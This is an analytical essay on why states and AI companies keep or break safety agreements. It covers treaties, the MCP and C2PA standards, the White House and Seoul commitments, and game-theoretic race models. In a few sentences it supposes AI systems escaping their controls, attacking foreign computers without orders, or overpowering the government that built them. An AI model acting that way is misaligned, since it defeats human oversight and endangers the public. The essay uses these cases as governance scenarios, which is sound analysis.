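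Outbreak reporting looks like another deep promise with no penalty for breaking it. *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of the problems facing the pandemic treaty, describes a proposal to include countries' health preparedness in the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of their economies. That might improve preparedness, but a penalty for late reports could also give a government that has already missed its deadline a reason to stay silent. The best evidence so far is that reporting increased when it brought help. Downs would count the threat to withhold such help as enforcement too, but under a definition that broad, almost any incentive to comply supports the theory, which makes it hard to refute.

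The tanker equipment rules are the best case for Downs and colleagues, who reinterpret Mitchell's findings as evidence for enforcement. Owners made a costly change, and ships without the right certificate risked detention. But the discharge limits also required a large change, and states agreed to them without any workable way to enforce them. Selection evidently does not stop governments from making promises that they or their industries will break. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and ideas have together done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

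### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

The managerial school and its critics disagree mainly about what happens after states adopt a rule. Fearon starts earlier, with the bargaining over terms that he says precedes nearly every agreement.

In Fearon's model, each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in. Let *x* be State 1's share of the yearly gains under its preferred deal and *y* its share under the other. State 2 gets the rest. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each state loses per year without a deal, and *r* the yearly discount rate. If both deals would be enforceable and neither state gives in at once, the expected wait is

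(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Suppose each state loses 0.5 a year while they argue.

| Choice of deals | Expected wait at a 5% discount rate | Expected wait at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 2.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 70–30 or 30–70 | 5 years | 12.5 years |

The more the terms matter to each side, the longer the sides are likely to argue. Real negotiators can propose compromises, but the model doesn't allow them, so its figures show only how the wait changes with the stakes and patience.

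This account helps explain the English test, which grew out of a coordination problem: pilots and controllers need a common language. English was the obvious choice because so many of them already used it, but choosing it put almost the whole burden of learning on non-English-speaking countries. Solving the coordination problem thus created a costly safety standard. It was also the kind of lopsided deal that is hard to enforce in Fearon's model. The model does not help explain cases where a government wants to comply but has no teachers.

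States are bargaining over outbreak reporting again, and are still arguing over what a country should get for sharing a dangerous pathogen. If states bargain hard only over deals they expect to hold, the long dispute over the Pandemic Agreement's annex may mean that governments expect the annex to matter. But they also negotiated at length over the existing health regulations, which have no penalties. Governments may value a treaty for other reasons, such as being seen to act after a disaster.

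The bargaining stage of Fearon's model explains why shipping states accepted a tanker rule that most of them thought unnecessary. Fearon treats a state as more powerful if it loses less when talks fail, and the United States could have imposed its own requirements at its ports without an agreement. Quick detection of cheating also helps cooperation in the model, which fits the different results of the two tanker rules. The model is less accurate about the penalty. Its states punish cheating by ceasing to cooperate, whereas port states detained substandard tankers rather than dumping oil themselves.

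As Fearon would expect, aviation, radio and shipping each have both coordination standards and costly safety standards. But once states have agreed on which radio phrases to use, very little enforcement is needed.

### What large studies of treaties find

The largest comparison of treaty effects, published in 2022, covers far more than these five cases. According to Democracy Without Borders, the researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. A co-author said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

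*Most existing international treaties do not work*, Global Strategy Lab's summary of its own study, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The study found no measurable progress from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, or security. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results.

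These results favour Downs and colleagues over the managerial school, which puts great weight on transparency. They also fit the table, where visible breaches continued if nobody acted on them. But the study also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialization and shared norms, and less through slow legal processes. That is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect. The two findings are compatible if a credible penalty helps establish what governments regard as normal.

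The human rights results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that states mean to comply with the treaties they sign. The study linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. In a statement from York University in Canada, one of the researchers suggested that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they expect few consequences for breaking them. Chayes and Chayes had made an exception to this assumption for human rights treaties, which they thought some states signed with no serious intention of complying.

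The study measured the effects of treaties, not compliance with them. States can fully obey a treaty that changes nothing, as with the whaling quotas. An average for a whole field can also hide a rule that worked. MARPOL contained both the discharge limits and the ballast tank requirement, and a single score for the treaty would hide the difference between them. Governments also decide which treaties get penalties, and they may add them where they already expect to cooperate, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

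*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares international regimes and describes an advantage that trade treaties have besides formal penalties. Members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so a country that raises a trade barrier can lose some of the access it gained to foreign markets. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. If a government mistreats its citizens, other governments have no concession to take back, and they would gain nothing by treating their own citizens worse.

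## What AI companies have adopted so far: connection protocols and safety commitments

AI companies have already adopted common standards for both coordination and safety, and their record gives some idea of which rules last in this field. It is only indirect evidence about states, because a government can force a company to follow a rule, but nobody can force a large state in the same way. Companies can also lose customers to competitors within weeks, so they may drop a costly rule sooner than a government would.

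### A common format for connecting AI systems

An AI assistant that checks a calendar or updates a customer database needs software to connect it to each service. Developers used to write a separate connector for each new data source. In November 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free common format for these connections. The owner of a service runs a program called an MCP server, which lists what the service can do, such as searching messages or creating an event. The assistant reads the list, picks a function and sends a request. The server then returns the result.

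The more companies use MCP, the more work it saves. Connecting ten assistants to 100 services would take 1,000 separate connectors without MCP but only 110 pieces of software with it, one for each assistant and each service. Adding an eleventh assistant would take 100 more connectors without MCP but only one more piece of software with it, and all 100 service owners would gain a new group of users without extra work. Abbott and Snidal associate this network effect with coordination games.

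Anthropic's rivals took up the format quickly. OpenAI announced its support on 26 March 2025, four months after the release (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Google had followed by 10 April (Tech Newsday, *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "a good protocol" that was becoming an open standard, according to Neowin. Nobody had threatened either company with a penalty. In December 2025 Google also announced MCP support for its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*, 2025).

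A company that builds on a rival's format risks the rival later changing it to suit itself. Anthropic reduced that risk in December 2025 by giving MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, MCP by then had more than 10,000 active public servers, and developers were downloading its two main software kits 97 million times a month. In July 2026 the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the four main MCP kits. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public registry that August.

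These counts overstate how much useful software there is. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed over half the projects it covered as low-value or abandoned. Actual use is a better measure, and it has also grown fast. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were triggering 98 times as many MCP requests as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Some of that growth came from OpenAI offering connected tools more widely.

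### The part of the protocol that developers neglect

MCP also covers security, where the incentives are weaker. A server on the open internet should normally check who is asking before sharing private data. The specification has included a standard login method since March 2025. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet and could use the tools of 40.55% of them without logging in. They also tested 119 servers that used the standard login method and found at least one flaw in each.

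Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold sensitive data, so the 40.55% is not a rate of violations. But one of these servers gave anybody access to more than 5,000 customer records, because a company had put an internal system online without a login.

A developer who gets the message format wrong finds out at once because the server doesn't work, but a server without a login works until somebody misuses it, and then much of the harm falls on the people whose data it holds. Kraishan found a similar weakness in how servers change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 4.2% had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name, and the protocol does not alert people who have already installed them. Many of these moves may be innocent, but an attacker who took over a trusted server could do the same.

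MCP is therefore a mixed standard of the kind Fearon would expect. As with a ship's safety certificate, everyone wants the common format, but some don't do the work that makes it safe to rely on.

### Labels on AI-made images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for documenting where an image, video or sound recording came from. A program that generates an image attaches a record of how it did so, with a digital signature. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. A social media platform can read the record and show its users a label. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) points out that a valid record does not prove that the content is true, so viewers still have to decide whether they trust whoever signed it.

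Part of the problem is coordination, since a label is useless if the platform can't read it. But the AI company pays to attach the label and the platform pays to display it, while the main benefit goes to viewers who might otherwise be fooled. The AI company may also lose users who don't want their images marked. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) describes the same problem with hidden marks in AI-written text, since users can switch to a competitor that doesn't add them. A news agency that labels its own photographs has a better reason to pay, because the label helps protect it from forgeries.

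C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but large platforms still fail to label many AI-made posts correctly. The publication Indicator tested five platforms by posting AI-made images and videos on them. In its first audit, in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or about a third. In the second, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

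Some of these failures came from poor coordination. Meta's image generator marks its output with an older kind of metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise, according to IPTC, the news industry body that maintains that format. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

Indicator found that Meta apparently does not add C2PA records to its own images, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. In a Washington Post test recorded by the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms stripped the marker from an AI video. Coordination does not explain either finding, and lack of capacity is not a convincing explanation for companies this large. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

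Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit. Upcoming labelling laws in California, South Korea and several other places may have helped, but two audits with different test images cannot show the cause.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

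Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question, and the whole group settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%.

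The results on sharing information are the most useful for comparing incentives, because the questions cover one subject but ask for more and more.

| What the company had to show | Share of the 16 companies that showed it (%) |
|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum for sharing information | 100.0 |
| Shares information with other companies | 56.3 |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information on risks | 43.8 |
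| Shares non-public information with government | 12.5 |

All 16 companies met the requirement of the first question by belonging to a consortium run by an American government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the requirement of the last question, by agreeing to let a government institute test their models directly. All 16, however, published what their models could do, which also advertises the models.

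The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot be higher than 20.8%.) This result does not fit a simple theory of cost and benefit well, because a company whose weights are stolen loses a valuable asset to its competitors. Many companies probably keep their security measures private to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories mostly do not develop models. Even so, the level of security that is profitable for a company may be lower than the level needed to protect everyone else from a stolen model.

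The companies scored best on labelling AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92.2%. But eight of them had no audio or image models and met most of the requirements automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still far better than Indicator's audits suggest. Wang and colleagues gave credit for published tools and work on common standards, while Indicator checked whether a label reached the viewer, which also depends on the platforms. The gap is similar to the one between ICAO's audit scores and pilots' actual English.

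### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. A framework describes which dangers from a model would be intolerable, how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

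Twelve companies had adopted frameworks of this kind by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. The Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, so these three already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments.

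California and New York have since passed laws that require some developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires the same of developers that follow it. Writing a framework costs a company less than stopping when its own limits require it to, and the promise to stop has proved harder to keep.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

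Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the danger levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that newer models were out before the results arrived. Second, governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety rules. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

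The company also feared that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A government has the same kind of reason to delay confirming an outbreak if it expects trade bans to follow.

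The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It moved several stricter measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic's old policy was less firm than many people thought, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if others were lax, and that it now starts with weaker ones and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches are conditional, but two companies that start strict can stay that way, while both can stay lax if each waits for the other.

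Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and that publishing a report that rates the risk as too high while defending the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation. They nonetheless came to view the new policy more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep.

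Other critics were harsher. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. A company can rewrite such a promise alone, but a state that wants to change a treaty must get the other parties to agree or withdraw.

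### Costly steps that no law required

Companies have sometimes paid for safety measures that the law didn't require. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards in its policy, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, the company built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to Anthropic, some other companies have added similar classifiers for biological weapons.

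These safeguards are evidence that competition doesn't rule out every costly step. But Anthropic found their cost reasonable, and they also protect the developer, which could face lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation if its model helped somebody make a weapon. A pause could set a company back much further. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about 15% of its lead by stopping for two weeks, and could lose all of it in an open-ended pause. A company's willingness to pay for classifiers is therefore weak evidence that it would stop work for a year.

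Two companies have also let outsiders watch them work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

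Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that a rival's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a comparable cost. If several companies made the same promise, one company's improvement could spread to the rest, unless it was much more expensive to copy.

### Other explanations for the gap

The safety promises were much vaguer than MCP, which may help explain, along with cost and competition, why companies adopted MCP so readily and kept the promises so unevenly. The White House commitments asked companies to protect children and advance privacy without explaining what would count as doing so, and the two scorers in the study initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their 480 judgements. A technical format can't be that vague, because programs that interpret it differently will fail to connect.

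Vagueness is sometimes deliberate, though, as Downs pointed out about treaties. Anthropic left its highest safety levels largely undefined, partly because nobody yet knew what they should require. It considered defining them so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

Secrecy could also make the record look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a company could protect its weights well and still score zero. The companies had promised to report on their models but had not otherwise agreed to publish evidence of compliance. Still, at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions about weight security, so some disclosure was possible. Secrecy explains even less of the failure to label images, because Indicator could check directly whether a label appeared.

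The newness of the field is a poor explanation for the difference, because MCP is 16 months younger than the first White House commitments. The difficulty of measuring danger is a better one. An engineer can find out in seconds whether two programs connect, but after months of work Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its biological threshold. A company in that position may not know whether it is complying, even if it wants to comply. Better tests would help, but a clear result would also make it harder to put off expensive safeguards, so a company under pressure from competitors might still prefer not to test too thoroughly.

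## Which incentives an international AI safety standard would face

A government may avoid testing an AI model too closely if a bad result would oblige it to slow its own industry. Besides requiring such a slowdown, an international standard could set rules for how governments test models, report accidents, supervise the companies on their territory and check new models before release. Governments might follow some of these rules willingly and neglect others.

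| Part of the standard | Likely type | Closest earlier case | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and test methods | Mostly a coordination standard | Standard radio phrases | A wrong phrase causes trouble within seconds, but a badly run test may never come to light |
| Incident reporting | Costly safety standard | Outbreak reporting | An outbreak spreads until others notice it, but an AI incident can stay inside one company |
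| Supervising developers | Costly safety standard | Flag states' duty to inspect ships | The leading developers are in a few powerful states that want the technology themselves |
| Testing before release | Costly safety standard with a large benefit at home | English test for pilots | A company can use a dangerous model internally before anyone has to test it |
| Limits or waiting periods on training | Depends on how large the danger is | Ban on deliberate jamming | A catastrophe would also hit the state that broke the rule |

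### Rules on testing and reporting

If every country tests for a dangerous ability in the same way, a company can test once and show the result to several governments. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, accordingly treats standard-setting as a coordination game and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. The research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations and risk-management standards among the areas where rivals can cooperate without giving up much competitive advantage. It compares these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards.

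Governments will find it easier to agree on a unit of measurement than on a threshold for regulation. Most treaty proposals measure a model by its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. Governments that accept the unit can still disagree about the threshold, because a lower one would subject more of their companies to regulation.

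A shared test also gives weaker feedback than a shared phrase. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's prompts can significantly change a model's score. A developer could therefore use the agreed test but choose the wording that makes its model look safest.

Incident reporting has worse incentives. A company that reports that its AI system escaped its controls may lose customers or face restrictions, while its competitors learn which fault to look for. Its government may not want to reveal how capable the system is. The prospect of help can encourage a country to report a disease outbreak, but help after an AI incident would mostly be technical advice, which may be worth little to the country with the best engineers. An AI incident is also easier to hide, since a model that misbehaves on a company's own computers may leave no trace abroad, and the most likely source of a leak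 is an employee.

One part of incident reporting, an emergency hotline, is close to pure coordination. If an AI system in one country attacks computers in another without orders, neither government wants the victim to mistake the attack for an act of war, so both gain from a channel that works.

### Rules on supervision and release

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. It bases this argument on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. Even if courts agreed, the record of flag states suggests that a legal duty would not be enough to make states comply.

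The people who can prevent harm from AI are also not those most exposed to it. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) considered developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but users and the general public most vulnerable to them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that strict national rules might lead governments to compete for AI companies, which can generally relocate easily. Open ship registries compete for shipowners in the same way.

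Relocation is probably harder for a leading developer today than for a shipowner, because a developer depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and specialised staff. The United States and China would also suffer much of the harm from an accident at home. Their main reason to be lenient is that they want the technology for their economies and armed forces, whereas a flag state mainly wants the fees.

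Testing an AI model before release gives a government a clear moment to act, like inspecting a new tanker before it enters service. But examiners have to infer what a model can do from a sample of its answers, as they do when testing a pilot's English. Scholefield and colleagues note that a model that cannot answer dangerous questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. If countries accepted each other's certificates, developers could look for the most lenient examiner, as some pilots do.

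Developers get some of the benefit of safety work, since a safer product brings fewer lawsuits and keeps customers. According to Askell and colleagues, drug companies face regulation, liability and customer pressure that have together raised the minimum level of safety, which is why they do not race to skip safety work. Release tests could raise the minimum for AI too, except for models that a company uses only internally. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents mandatory safety testing as something nations could agree on without agreeing to direct limits on what AI can do.

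Limits on training would require more of states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually use it for a halt that might have to last decades. Like the ban on jamming satellite signals, a halt mainly requires restraint, and rivalry tempts states to break it. But jamming mostly harms other states, while a state that loses control of an AI system could destroy itself too. Whether that prospect is enough to restrain states depends on the size of the danger.

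### An example with two sides

This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentives change. Two sides each decide whether to comply with a safety standard or skip it. If both comply, each gets 0. A side that skips alone gains *g* by getting ahead, and the side that falls behind loses *h*. If both skip, neither gets ahead. Each side loses *L* in a catastrophe. The first side to skip adds *p* to the probability of catastrophe, and the second adds *q*.

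| | Side 2 complies | Side 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 complies** | 0, 0 | −*h* − *pL*, *g* − *pL* |
| **Side 1 skips** | *g* − *pL*, −*h* − *pL* | −(*p* + *q*)*L*, −(*p* + *q*)*L* |

If Side 2 complies, Side 1 gains by skipping only when *g* is greater than *pL*. If Side 2 skips, Side 1 bears the loss *pL* whatever it does, so it compares *h*, the harm from falling behind, with *qL*, the danger it would add by skipping too.

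| Condition | Game | Best choice for each side |
|---|---|---|
| *g* > *pL* and *h* > *qL* | Prisoner's dilemma | Skip, whatever the other does |
| *pL* > *g* and *h* > *qL* | Stag hunt | Do what the other does |
| *pL* > *g* and *qL* > *h* | Harmony, in Keohane's sense | Comply, whatever the other does |

Let *g* be 2, *h* be 3, *L* be 50 and *q* be 0.02. The next table shows Side 1's payoffs for two values of *p*.

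| Outcome | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 |
| Side 1 skips alone | 1 | −3 |
| Side 1 complies alone | −4 | −8 |
| Both skip | −2 | −6 |

When *p* is 0.02, skipping is better for Side 1 whatever Side 2 does. It yields 1 rather than 0 if Side 2 complies, and −2 rather than −4 if Side 2 skips. Both sides therefore skip, and each gets −2. When *p* is 0.1, a side that skips alone loses 3, so it would rather comply if the other does. This preference changes at *p* = 0.04, where the added danger cancels the gain from getting ahead.

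In the stag hunt, each side still needs some confidence in the other. Let *t* be the probability, in Side 1's judgement, that Side 2 will comply. Side 1 does at least as well by complying if

*t* ≥ (*h* − *qL*) / [(*h* − *qL*) + (*pL* − *g*)].

| *p* | Confidence needed to comply |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.06 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20% |

A worse catastrophe has a similar effect. If *p* and *q* are both 0.02, the sides face a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is below 100 and a stag hunt when *L* is between 100 and 150. Above 150, each side complies even if the other doesn't.

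The example assumes that the standard has no downside if both sides follow it, but real standards delay useful products. If each side loses more than (*p* + *q*)*L* from the delay, which is 2 when *p* is 0.02, both are better off without the standard. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar limit in a model where developers who skip precautions work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping makes them 1.5 times as fast, individual and common interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and above it they choose safety on their own. Han and colleagues therefore prefer to penalize only developers who break a promise to be safe.

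### When the sides disagree about the danger

Suppose Side 1 believes *p* is 0.1 and Side 2 believes it is 0.02. Side 2 sees a prisoner's dilemma and skips. Side 1 would comply if Side 2 did, but it expects Side 2 to skip, so it skips too, for a payoff of −6 instead of −8. By Side 1's estimate, the two sides have together added 12 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

Better inspections would not help here, because Side 1 already knows what Side 2 will do. To comply, Side 2 would need either evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks or a penalty for skipping, such as trade measures. A penalty of more than 1 would make it comply as long as Side 1 did, and a penalty of more than 2 would make it comply whatever Side 1 did.

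Two sides that agree about the danger can still both fail to comply if neither knows that the other agrees. If both believe that *p* is 0.1 but each thinks the other is less than 40% likely to comply, neither complies. Assurances are weak evidence, because a side that secretly puts *p* at 0.02 also gains by persuading the other to comply.

Shared test methods could therefore matter more than their low cost suggests. If both governments trust the same test, its result can change both estimates at once. But the estimates could also fall. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, which can cancel or even reverse the improvement. In the example, suppose a new safety technique cuts *p* from 0.06 to 0.03. The two sides could both comply and add no danger at 0.06, but at 0.03 both skip the standard and add 5 percentage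 points of danger.

Published estimates of the danger leave plenty of room for disagreement. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave, on average, a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, the figure was still above 10%, so by their estimates, skipping those precautions would add less than 11.5 percentage points. The survey also counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than the human extinction some people fear. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3%.

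### Why some researchers expect a race

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security depends on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula contains no loss from a catastrophe, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. Omitting that loss is equivalent to setting *p* and *q* to zero in the two-sided example.

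*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe but concludes that its size won't deter anyone from racing, because every player suffers the same loss and it cancels out of the decision. In the example, *pL* also cancels once the other side has skipped. If *q* is also zero, even an enormous *L* gives a side no reason to hold back alone. But *pL* does not cancel while the other side is still complying, because the danger then depends on what the first side does. The argument is much stronger for a race that has already begun than for one that both sides could still avoid.

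An earlier model shows how a race can erode safety step by step. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Capability varies between 0 and μ, so a small μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the risk of disaster is

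1 − μ/(*en*)

whenever μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More hostility between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in these cases so does having more teams. Surprisingly, more information about rivals also raises the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. This last result seems to count against the openness that inspections require, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their safety level only once and cannot make or enforce an agreement.

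Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about openness with a model in which two companies watch and respond to each other. Each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable result in the main version of the model. At medium risk, the companies may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. These three ranges correspond roughly to the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony in the two-sided example.

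Suppose profits at two equally advanced companies would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies can. If they slow down to keep pace with safety research, they give up 10 percentage points of growth a year. Both do better by holding back together if racing would bring a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. Secrecy makes this harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

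Rival states are seldom equally advanced. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that is behind will gamble on an unsafe technology if it is close to the leader and very hostile to it. A state that is further behind or less hostile waits until it has caught up. A single rule may therefore need to offer the second-placed state something extra, since that state has the most to gain from breaking it.

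### Why others expect restraint

Askell and colleagues start from a prisoner's dilemma among companies but treat the payoffs as something people can change. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that cheats gains little, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. In the example, lowering *g* or *h* or finding evidence that *p* is high would help to meet these conditions. They also point out that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, both *g* and *h* are smaller than racing companies suppose.

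*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a problem of trust. The case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, assumes that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, a nuclear-armed rival may attack the project before it is finished. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the government that built it. Even if people kept control of the system, the few who had it could escape democratic checks.

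In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do so, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. This conclusion depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. In the two-sided example with *p* = 0.1, the required confidence was 40%.

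Katzke and Futerman also explain how a cautious government could end up racing. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10% would reverse the decision.

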